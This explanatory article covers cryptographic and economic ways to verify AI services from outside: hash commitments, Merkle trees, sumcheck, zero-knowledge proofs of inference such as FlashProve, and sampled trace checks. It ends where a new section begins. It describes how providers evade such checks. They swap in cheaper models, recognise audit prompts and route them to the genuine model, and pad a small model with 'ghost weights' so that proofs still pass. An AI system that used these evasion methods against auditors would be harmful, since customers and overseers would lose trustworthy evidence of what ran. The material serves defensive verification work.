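# Cryptographic and economic commitment devices for verifying AI behaviour from outside, and their limits

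## Which claims about an AI system an outsider might want checked, and the basic tools

Verifying AI behaviour from outside means letting people who do not control an AI system check what its developer or operator claims about it. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. Most of the devices for this come from cryptography and economics. Cryptographic devices commit the prover to data in advance or prove that a computation ran as stated, while economic devices use deposits, rewards and penalties to make false claims expensive. Engineers developed most of these devices for other purposes, such as outsourced computing and cryptocurrencies, and researchers later adapted them to machine learning.

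The plainest case is a customer who pays for one model and cannot tell whether another one answered. Businesses and researchers usually reach large language models through an API (application programming interface), which takes in a prompt and returns text. The customer sees the text and the bill, but the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, stay on the provider's machines. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a provider might cheat. A smaller model, or a copy of the right model with its weights rounded to lower precision, takes less memory and computing time. A provider might also reroute requests to another model because the advertised one is overloaded. The paper formally defines an honest provider as one whose answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's for every prompt customers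 send.

Some sellers appear to fail this standard. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They audited three resellers in depth, testing eight models at each. Their main tool, LLMmap, puts a fixed set of questions to a model and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and at two resellers "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the tool raised false alarms in 3% of cases, so such errors alone can hardly explain 11 mismatches. The researchers note that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it. Some of the mismatches are also odd, such as one reseller's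 GPT-5-mini matching the larger GPT-5, a substitution that would not save the reseller money.

A customer can rarely tell from the answers whether a provider is running the model it claims. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that one reseller appeared to be serving in place of GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was clear only on competition mathematics, where the scores were 3.33% and 14.44%. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its lower-precision copy, accuracy stayed around 50%, the level of chance. A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which no single response will reveal. Honest providers also choose their own sampling settings and hidden default instructions, which change the text too. *API-TAIL*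 (2026), an auditing method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem, but it needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which the customers of a closed model do not have.

### Claims in order of difficulty

Which model answered is only the easiest of the claims that an outsider might want checked. Roughly in order of difficulty, they are:

1. Which model ran. The verifier needs to know that the weights in use are the ones the provider named.
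2. Whether it ran correctly. The right weights give wrong answers if the provider cuts the prompt short or misconfigures the software. Gemini-2.5-flash may be a case of this. LLMmap recognised it at all three resellers (at one of them with a loose fit), yet its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 83.82% through the official API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.
3. How the developer trained it. Training can occupy thousands of chips for months, on data the developer will not show. Many of the interesting claims are also negative, for instance that the data did not include a certain kind of material, and absence is hard to demonstrate.
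4. How it scored on a test. The verifier has to know that the model ran correctly on every question, that the questions were not in the training data, and that the developer did not run the test twenty times and report the best result.
5. What it did in one case. If an AI agent refused a customer a refund, checking its conduct takes a faithful record of what the agent saw and did, and often a judgement on whether the refusal was reasonable.
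6. How it will act in future. Here there is no finished computation to examine, and nobody knows yet what inputs the system will meet.

The order is a rule of thumb, because a narrow claim about training, such as an upper limit on the number of chips, may be easier to check than the correctness of a billion answers.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps explain why these claims get harder to check. It divides an automated decision into an intent, a program, an input and an output. For example, someone wants a car to stop at stop signs (intent), so software looks for stop signs (program) in camera images (input) and signals the car to brake (output). Computational integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Data integrity means that the input came from the stated source, but the source may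 still be wrong. A program can provably fetch a weather report from a particular site even if the report is inaccurate. Neither property covers whether the program does what the person wanted. Claims about which model ran, and whether it ran correctly, depend on computational integrity. The refund case also depends on data integrity. Claims about future conduct depend above all on whether the program matches the intent, which is where cryptography helps least.

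### Hash functions and commitments

Before anyone can check a claim about a model, the prover has to fix which model the claim is about. The basic tool for this is a hash function, a public procedure *H* that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single bit of the input changes about half the output bits, in no visible pattern. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to work back from an output to an input, or to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. But if *H* has *n* output bits and no structural weakness, finding one takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or 2^128 for SHA-256, which is far more than anyone can feasibly compute.

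A commitment uses *H* to fix data without showing it. To commit to data *m*, the prover draws a long random value *r*, computes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

and publishes *c*. To open the commitment later, the prover hands over *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*.

The commitment is binding if the prover cannot open it to different data. Opening *c* to some other *m*′ would take an *r*′ with *H*(*r*′, *m*′) = *H*(*r*, *m*), which would be a collision. The length of *r* must be fixed, or a prover could move the boundary between *r* and *m* and present the same bits as a different pair. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn *m* from *c*. This requires more than collision resistance. The usual argument treats the outputs of *H* as if they were random, so *c* is useless to anyone without *r*. Both properties hold only against parties with limited computing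 power, and only until someone finds a weakness in *H*.

The random value matters because much of what people commit to is easy to guess. If a developer commits to a test score, a whole number from 0 to 100, without *r*, anyone can hash all 101 candidates and see which one gives *c*. With a secret *r* of 256 bits, a guesser would also have to find *r* among 2^256 possibilities. Leaving out *r* also means that equal data give equal commitments, so an observer can tell that two products run on the same weights or that a supposed update changed nothing. When the data are public, as with an open model, *r* is unnecessary, and a plain hash lets any user confirm that a downloaded file is genuine.

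Anthropic already uses hashes to commit to claims about what AI systems have found. Its *About this dashboard* describes a public ledger of software flaws, in which each entry is a 512-bit hash of a record containing the flaw's description, location, severity rating and steps to reproduce it. Until the software's maintainer has heard about the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and a date. After disclosure, anyone can download the record, hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If a security firm later revises the severity, the new rating appears next to the original. The record also contains the hash of a file that demonstrates the flaw, so the published hash fixes that file too. The date is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic notes that it can be earlier than the day the hash was first computed or listed. The hash shows that the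 record existed by the time outsiders could see the hash, but they have to rely on Anthropic's word for any earlier date.

### Opening one part of a large file

To check a single hash of a model's weights, the verifier needs the whole file. A Merkle tree lets the prover reveal one part and keep the rest hidden. For a file of weights split into eight chunks, *m*1 to *m*8, the prover hashes each chunk with its own random value, so that h1 = *H*(*r*1, *m*1) and so on. The prover then hashes the results in pairs, so that h12 = *H*(h1, h2), and continues until one hash remains, called the root.

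```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The prover publishes only the root. To open chunk 3, the prover sends *m*3, *r*3 and the sibling hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from the chunk, h34 from h3 and h4, h1234 from h12 and h34, and the root from h1234 and h5678. If the result equals the published root, the chunk is the one the prover committed to.

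The reason a prover cannot cheat is the same as before. Imagine two different versions of chunk 3 that both lead to the same root. The two calculations start from different data and end in the same value, so at some level different inputs must have produced the same hash, and there the prover has found a collision. (Practical designs also mark chunks and inner hashes differently, so that nobody can present one as the other.)

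The number of sibling hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of chunks. A model with 30 billion two-byte weights takes up 60 gigabytes. If it is split into 2^20 (about a million) chunks, each chunk holds about 57 kilobytes, and opening one takes 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The separate random values are worth the small overhead because many models are adapted from public ones. Without the random values, an observer could hash the public model's chunks and learn from any sibling hash at the bottom of the tree whether the developer had left the corresponding chunk unchanged.

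A commitment to weights only fixes a file. A provider can still commit to the advertised model and answer with another. Ruling this out requires a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model produced a given answer. A provider could also show different commitments to different customers, so commitments should be published where everyone sees the same record.

### The other meaning of commitment

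Game theorists use the word commitment differently, to mean making a promise impossible to break or attaching a penalty to breaking it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws out the steering wheel, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. The other driver has to see this happen, because a promise gives the other side no reason to act differently unless they can see that it is binding.

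A cryptographic commitment binds its maker to data, while a commitment in the game-theory sense binds its maker to an action. A developer that publishes the hash of its safety policy cannot later pass off a different wording as the original, but it can still ignore the policy or refuse to reveal the text behind the hash.

A deposit can give someone a financial reason to open a commitment. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder might publish a hash of their bid, which prevents them from changing it, and put down a deposit that they lose if they don't open the bid on time. Such an auction can run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, where a program holds the deposits and pays them out by rule. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, propose devices of this kind for cooperation among AI systems. They argue that existing commitment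 mechanisms have weaknesses in privacy and integrity, and that users or the mediator running the mechanism may manipulate it.

A stake is a deposit that a party puts at risk when making a claim, and slashing means the party loses that stake if the claim turns out to be false. Whether this deters false claims depends on the size of the stake and the chance of getting caught. In a falsification game, a claim stands unless a challenger refutes it within a set time, and a successful challenger receives a payment. All of these tools act on a system or its operator from outside. An internal structural mechanism is instead a constraint on behaviour built into the AI system's architecture, training or internal monitors. One example is training a model to refuse certain requests.

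### Kernel and context

These devices still require trust, but they change what has to be trusted. Recent writing on agreements between people and AI systems distinguishes the kernel, which is the checking mechanism itself, from the context, which is everything that must hold for the mechanism's result to mean what people want it to mean. In its example, a child gets a new video game on condition of not playing it during exam week, and parent and child lock the game and the console in a time-delay safe. The parent can inspect the kernel by checking that the door locks, the timer works and the lock is sturdy. But the context includes whether the child plays at a friend's house or buys a second console, and the parent can't check that by inspecting the safe.

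Model fingerprinting also has a kernel and a context. The kernel is the statistical test, whose error rates researchers can measure on models they run themselves. The context includes the assumption that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could violate this assumption by recognising well-known test prompts, sending them to the genuine model and giving everyone else a cheaper one. The test would then work perfectly, but its result would be misleading. The context also includes when the test was run, since an endpoint that passes this week may run on another model next week.

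Two failures in cryptocurrency show how differently the two kinds of trust break down. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in the program behind The DAO, a collectively owned investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million. That was a failure of the kernel, and a proof that the code was correct might have prevented it. The currency UST collapsed in 2022 without any bug in its code. Its program was meant to hold the price at one dollar by letting people exchange UST for a companion currency, LUNA, which worked as long as people believed LUNA was worth something. When they stopped believing that, about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week.

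Checks also differ in when they take effect. The safe works before the act by keeping the child from playing. Instead of the safe or alongside it, the parent could install an app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the console. A week without alerts confirms that the child kept the promise, but an alert arrives after the child has already broken it, and its usefulness depends on how well the parent can respond. A proof that an AI service ran the right model also comes after the computation, but that is early enough if the customer waits for it before relying on the answer. If an AI agent can transfer money, a check that finishes after the transfer cannot by itself prevent it. The check can still influence the decision beforehand if the operator has put up a stake and expects to lose it when the check finds a violation.

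## Proving that a committed model produced a given answer

A customer who has a committed model's weights and enough hardware can check an answer by running the model on the same prompt and comparing the results. Customers of a closed model lack the weights, and few customers have the hardware to run a large open model. A zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the prover, lets customers check the answer without either. *Hollow-LLM Attack*, by Gong, Liu and Li, describes the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the model's architecture *A* (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect) and a commitment *C* to its weights. For a prompt *x*, it returns an answer *y* with a proof *π*. The customer then runs a checking program on *A*, *x*, *y*, *C* and *π*, and the program accepts or rejects.

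### Turning a forward pass into equations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers, sends these through dozens of layers and ends with a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying matrices of weights by matrices of activations, the numbers passed between layers. To prove that a pass ran correctly, the prover expresses it as equations between whole numbers. It then has to convince the verifier that all the equations hold, without showing the weights or making the verifier redo the work.

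The equations use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by *p*. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Numbers in the field never grow too long to store or need rounding. Two different polynomials of degree *d* over a field take the same value at no more than *d* points, so if a prover replaces the true polynomial with a false one, checking a random point from a large field will almost certainly reveal the difference.

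The commitment also has to support random checks. With a plain Merkle tree over the weights, a verifier would detect one altered chunk only by happening to open it. Hash-based proof systems therefore first encode the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes a large share of the encoded file. The prover then builds the Merkle tree over the encoded file, and a modest number of random openings is enough to catch a substitution.

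### A small sumcheck

Sumcheck, a protocol from around 1990, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Each number that comes out of a matrix product is such a sum, of weights times the matching activations. Take the weights 2, 3, 1 and 4 and the activations 5, 1, 2 and 3. The prover claims that the products add up to 10 + 3 + 2 + 12 = 27. Label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and write the weights and activations as polynomials that take the right values there:

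*w*(*X*, *Y*) = 2 − *X* + *Y* + 2*XY*

*a*(*X*, *Y*) = 5 − 3*X* − 4*Y* + 5*XY*

The claim is now that the sum of *w* × *a* over the four positions is 27. The arithmetic is modulo the prime 1,009, so −1 is the same as 1,008.

1. The prover adds up *w* × *a* over *Y* = 0 and *Y* = 1 only, and sends the resulting polynomial in *X*, which is 13 − 4*X* + 5*X*². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 13 and 14, add up to 27.
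2. The verifier picks a random number for *X*, say 3, where this polynomial equals 46. The prover now has to justify 46, and sends *w* × *a* with *X* = 3 filled in, which is 4 − 39*Y* + 77*Y*². The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 42, add up to 46.
3. The verifier picks a random number for *Y*, say 2, where the second polynomial equals 234. It remains to check that *w*(3, 2) × *a*(3, 2) is 234, and it is, because the two values are 13 and 18.

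Suppose the prover had claimed 28. The true polynomial in the first step adds up to 27, so the prover would have to send a false one, such as 13 − 3*X* + 5*X*². Since both have degree 2, they agree at no more than two of the 1,009 points. At any other point, the prover has to defend another false number in the next step, where the same problem arises. The chance that the false claim is accepted is at most 4 in 1,009. Real systems draw their random numbers from far larger fields, with about 2^128 elements, which makes the chance negligible.

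The savings grow with the size of the sum. A sum of a million products takes about 20 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. One sumcheck can also cover a whole matrix product, because an error in any entry of the result changes the result's polynomial at almost every point, so the verifier needs to test only one point. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the extra work of proving the result is roughly proportional to the 17 million entries in each matrix.

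The verifier still needs the two final values, 13 and 18 in the example. The first depends on the weights, and the prover backs it up by opening parts of the commitment. The second depends on the layer's input, which is the output of the previous layer. The prover therefore runs another sumcheck for the previous layer and continues backwards until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

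### Rounding, softmax and floating-point numbers

Equations in a field can express addition and multiplication, but a model also has to round, compare, divide and take exponentials. Softmax, for example, takes a list of scores *z*1, …, *z*n and divides each exp(*z*i) by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Attention layers use it to set how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

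The prover handles such steps by supplying the result and showing that it is correct. To divide 1,234 by 100 and round down, it supplies the quotient 12 and the remainder 34, and the equations require that 1,234 = 12 × 100 + 34. They must also require the remainder to be between 0 and 99, or a prover could supply 11 and 134. For exponentials, designers fix a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. A table for all 32-bit inputs would have over four billion rows, but because exp(*a* + *b*) = exp(*a*) × exp(*b*), a designer can split the input into two 16-bit parts and use two tables of 65,536 rows each.

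Rounding numbers and computing exponentials take little time on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, but proving these steps takes a lot of work. One sumcheck covers billions of multiplications, while each rounded number and each exponential requires its own supplied values and lookups. For a text of 1,024 tokens, where each token attends to itself and all earlier ones, a single attention head computes 524,800 exponentials. Large models have dozens of heads in each of dozens of layers.

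Floating-point numbers make the problem much worse. Models normally run on these numbers, which store a few digits and an exponent, and every addition rounds the result. A prover would have to account for billions of roundings in a single matrix product. The order of the additions also affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs may add in a different order depending on how many requests they handle at once, so an honest provider can get slightly different scores from the same weights and prompt, and occasionally a different token.

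Proof systems avoid the rounding problems of floating-point arithmetic by working with whole numbers. The developer multiplies the weights and activations by a scale factor and rounds them. Sums are then exact in any order, and the model needs to round only once after each matrix product. But the proof applies to this integer version of the model, whose answers may differ from the floating-point version's.

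### One file instead of a conversation

In the sumcheck example, the verifier chose 3 and 2 only after seeing the prover's polynomials. A prover who knew the numbers in advance could have cheated. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's choices with hashes. The prover hashes the statement, the commitment and the first polynomial to get the first random number, then includes the second polynomial in the hash to get the next, and so on. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so one file can convince every verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method in a system that covers softmax and normalisation as well as matrix products, and applies the system to a converted version of a DeepSeek model.

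Fiat–Shamir also lets a cheating prover retry in private, changing a false polynomial until the hash gives a favourable number. This would take a few hundred attempts at odds of 4 in 1,009, but it is infeasible at odds of 1 in 2^128.

The proof must also keep the weights secret. In the example, *w*(3, 2) = 13 is a linear equation in the four weights, and four such equations would usually reveal them all. Provers therefore mix random values into what they send. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool called VEIL that adds zero-knowledge to some hash-based proof systems with only about 3% more work for the prover.

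### FlashProve

Early systems could handle only small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved inference by GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in under 25 seconds. They reported speedups of about 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems. Gong and colleagues report that another system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove inference by a model with 13 billion weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at several institutions, including EPFL and MIT, released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs address not only secret substitution but also attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

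Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of it. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report based on FlashProve's technical report, explains how the system uses this. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs. Each token uses about 17 billion weights. FlashProve proves only the work of the experts that ran, and also proves that the router chose them correctly, without revealing which they were. The prover keeps about 232 GB of weights in ordinary memory and loads them in segments, so one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, is enough.

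The provider first takes about 39 minutes to encode and commit to the weights. This commitment is enough for roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving a single 1,024-token request then takes about 58 seconds. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds per request and about 110 tokens per second. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it without a GPU in about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one.

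The only earlier proof for the same model, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. It came from an open-source system called VerInf, for which 孙 gives further figures:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | one DGX Spark, a desktop computer | one H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, about 9 seconds in a batch of 24 |
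| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

Part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware, and the two tests involved proving slightly different tasks. But proof size does not depend on the machine's speed, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts the whole window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token. 孙 reports that covering every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, which is plausible because a forward pass over a finished text computes scores at every position anyway. The speed in that test was about 39 reply tokens a second.

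Proving an answer still takes far more GPU time than producing it. The researchers' baseline was an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick running on eight H100s under vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Proving a batch took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the highest load they tested, which Anthropic rounds to a range of 70 to 95. The comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole text at once. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple would probably be lower for a complete service that gives long replies. Even then, a provider that wanted to prove every answer would need many times as many GPUs as it has now.

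The window is also small. The prompt and reply together must fit in 1,024 tokens, about 750 English words, so a prompt containing a long contract would not fit. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window, with benchmarks that the company labels as alpha results.

FlashProve's tests used integer arithmetic and greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest score. The integer model came from publicly available 4-bit weights, so a provider that serves a floating-point version could give honest answers that fail the check. Chatbots also commonly pick tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Gong and colleagues describe how a proof can include this by using a public, committed seed to determine the random choices, so that the same prompt, weights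 and seed always give the same reply. The provider should not be able to choose the seed after seeing the prompt, or it could try seeds until it got a reply it liked.

FlashProve sends the answer first and produces the proof afterwards on separate hardware. The customer doesn't have to wait for the proof, but may act on a tampered answer before it is checked. If an attacker uses a reply to smuggle out secret information, a failed check comes too late to stop the leak. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

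### What the customer can conclude

When FlashProve's verifier accepts a proof for one output token, the customer can conclude the following:

> Whoever made the proof knew weights *W* that open the commitment *C*, and the integer program for architecture *A*, run with *W* on the token sequence *x*, gives *y* the highest score of all possible next tokens.

If the proof covers a whole reply, the same holds at every position in it. It matters that the prover knew the weights, because hash functions have collisions. Many different files that open *C* may exist in principle, so the mere existence of suitable weights would mean little. The conclusion can still be false, but the designers aimed for 128-bit security, so forging a proof should take on the order of 2^128 steps.

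Such a proof establishes less than some of its proposed uses require. Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove, before releasing software, that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens examining a patch without finding a flaw. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce the proofs in about two and a half hours. But the tokens would be split across almost a thousand separate context windows, each too small to hold a long program. A developer who wanted a clean result could also give the model vague instructions or show it only harmless parts of the patch, and someone checking the proof would have to read the prompts to notice.

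### A poor model from the start

The conclusion ties an answer to a commitment, but the commitment could be to a bad model. This is easy to rule out for an open model like Maverick, because the provider can reveal the random values it used in the commitment and anyone with the public weights can recompute it. Customers of a closed model need some other reason to trust the model behind *C*, such as testing by independent evaluators. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) argues for proving which version of a model is running, so that users can tell whether it is the version that third parties evaluated or a modified one, for which the results no longer hold.

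Without such a link, even a model's size can mislead. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can commit to a "hollow LLM", which has the advertised number of weights but costs much less to run. The provider enlarges a small model with "ghost weights" that don't change its answers. It can then serve customers with the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

One of their two constructions adds useless layers to the model. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds corrections of the form *F*(*X*) × *M* to its input *X*, where *F* stands for the layer's calculations and *M* is a matrix of weights. The simplest way to make a layer useless is to fill *M* with zeros, so that the layer outputs *X* unchanged. A provider could declare 80 layers, make 40 of them useless and skip those when answering customers. All the equations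 would still hold, and nobody would see the zeros because the proof is zero-knowledge.

The other construction makes the model wider. The provider replaces each list of activations *v* with two copies, (*v*, *v*), and each weight matrix with a larger one that has two copies of the original on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The larger matrix has four times as many entries. Normalisation still works because (*v*, *v*) has the same average and spread as *v*. When answering customers, the provider computes *v* once and ignores the copy.

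Neither construction needs any training, and the answers are as good as the small model's. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system remains sound, because the large model would have given the same answers. The proof shows that the equations hold, but it does not show how much computation went into the answer. Some public descriptions blur this difference. A glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, describes the certificate as containing details such as the model's size and confirming that a computation took place.

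The attack saves a provider the most money when it proves only a few of its answers. The proof still has to cover the whole declared architecture, so if every answer needed a proof at 70 times the cost of inference, a cheaper forward pass would save little. The attack fails when the weights are public, a case the paper excludes. Behavioural tests might expose a model that is declared large but performs like a small one, though performance does not follow size closely enough to make this certain. The attack is most harmful where prices or rules depend on a model's declared size. It does less harm to a customer who chose the model for its results on independent tests, because the customer still gets the performance those tests measured.

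### Hidden instructions

Many providers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the customer's message and keep it secret. To check a FlashProve proof, the customer needs the full input *x*, which includes the system prompt, so the provider would have to reveal it. If the provider leaves the system prompt out of *x*, the proof will normally fail, because the committed model would have given a different answer without those instructions.

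A different design could keep the system prompt secret. The provider would commit to the prompt as well as to the weights and prove that the model's input consisted of the committed prompt followed by the customer's message. Customers could then check that the prompt stayed the same from one week to the next, or that everyone got the same one. But the proofs would still be valid if the prompt told the model to recommend the provider's own products. To rule this out, someone the customers trust would have to read the prompt, or the provider would have to prove something specific about it, such as that it does not contain a certain brand name.

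The same difficulty arises with models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Each token of the answer depends on that reasoning, so the provider has to show it to the customer or commit to it too.

### Code and specifications

Soundness depends first on the equations. If a designer forgets to require that a remainder lies between 0 and 99, a prover can satisfy every equation with a wrong result, even if the cryptography is secure. The Fiat–Shamir step also has to hash everything the prover could adjust afterwards, and the verifier program has to work as its designers intended.

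FlashProve's developers tried to reduce these risks with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team turned to Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (honest proofs pass), sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which accepts only what the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof.

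Pogorelec explains that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and that someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. A customer who uses the C++ verifier relies on testing, and a finite set of test proofs may miss a malicious one on which it disagrees with the slow verifier. A cautious customer could run the slow verifier whenever a lot depends on the answer. The Lean theorem also depends on its assumptions. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, used Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL. This gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but it did not test whether those assumptions are true.

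Nobody has formally verified the prover's code. This is a greater risk for the provider than for the customer, because a sound verifier rejects false claims however the prover produced them. But if the prover's code fails to mix in enough randomness, proofs could pass every check and still leak information about the provider's weights.

### When cryptographic assumptions fail

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both nevertheless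 moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether it affects any proof system for AI. But it shows that an assumption can weaken without most of its users knowing. It also shows that AI developers, who often make the claims that others want to check, may be the first to find out.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic claims make it secure against quantum computers, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). Many other proof systems rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A prover who could solve the mathematical problem behind a common type of elliptic-curve commitment could open even old commitments of that type to any data it liked. Hash-based designs avoid that danger, but are still exposed to newly discovered weaknesses in their hash function.

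The damage from a weakness in the hash function would depend on its kind. If people could find collisions, a dishonest developer could prepare two models with the same commitment and later open whichever one suited it. Commitments made before the discovery would be safer, because to change one the developer would have to find a second input for a hash that is already fixed. For an intact 256-bit hash, that takes about 2^256 attempts, compared with 2^128 for a collision. But the customer would have to be sure of the commitment's date and that the developer had not known about the weakness at the time. If second inputs also became easy to find, old commitments would no longer be binding.

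A weakness that let a prover steer the hashes in the Fiat–Shamir step would also let the prover forge new proofs, even for an old commitment. A proof checked and recorded before anyone discovered the weakness would still be good evidence. Secrecy is harder to protect, because a provider cannot recall commitments and proofs that others have already copied. If people learned to work backwards from the hashes, they might recover parts of the weights from years-old files.

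Developers can sign a commitment to show that it comes from them. If the signature scheme were broken, an impostor could publish a commitment in a developer's name, and the developer could disown a genuine one by blaming a forger. Public logs that many parties copy would help, since they record what was published before the break. To prepare for a break in the hash function, a developer can make a new commitment with a stronger one and prove that it contains the same weights as the old commitment, as long as the old hash function is still secure at that point.

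## Cheaper checks by sampling, fingerprinting and trusted hardware

A full proof of inference covers every multiplication a model performs, and proving an answer with FlashProve takes at least 70 times as much GPU time as computing it. Other checks cover less and require much less work from the provider. The verifier can recompute a few randomly chosen steps, compare a fingerprint of the model's internal values with a known one, or rely on a chip that reports which program it is running. However, the verifier may miss cheating or, when relying on a chip, has to trust its manufacturer.

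### Opening random paths through a computation

Each layer of a model combines the activations from the layer before it into new ones. The execution trace of an answer is the full list of activations computed to produce it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose checking a small random part of this trace in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Three of them work at Offchain Labs, which develops the Arbitrum blockchain. Their protocol has four steps and assumes that somebody has already published a correct commitment to the model's weights.

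1. The provider runs the model and sends the answer, together with the root of a Merkle tree over the whole trace.
2. The verifier picks a random activation in the output layer, then a random one among those that feed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
3. The provider opens the activations on this path, all the activations that feed into them, and the weights in between.
4. The verifier recomputes each activation on the path and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

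In a toy network with inputs 3 and 1, the hidden activations are *h*1 = 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and *h*2 = 3 + 1 = 4, and the output is *h*1 + 2 × *h*2 = 13. For a claimed output of 15 to match the values that feed into it, the provider also has to misstate a hidden activation, for example by claiming that *h*2 is 5. The verifier recomputes *h*2 and rejects the answer if the path runs through it, but accepts the answer if the path runs through *h*1, since the claimed values are consistent at every step it checks.

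The path has to be unpredictable when the provider commits to the trace. The Fiat–Shamir transform is poorly suited to this because a provider could privately try new commitments until the path avoided the falsified part of the trace. The randomness has to come from the verifier or from a public source that the provider cannot influence.

Anchuri and colleagues also considered checking single activations at random places. But in their experiments, the traces of different models usually diverged only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even if the provider had run a different model. A path always connects the answer to the prompt, and the provider cannot change the prompt.

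### Do different models leave different traces?

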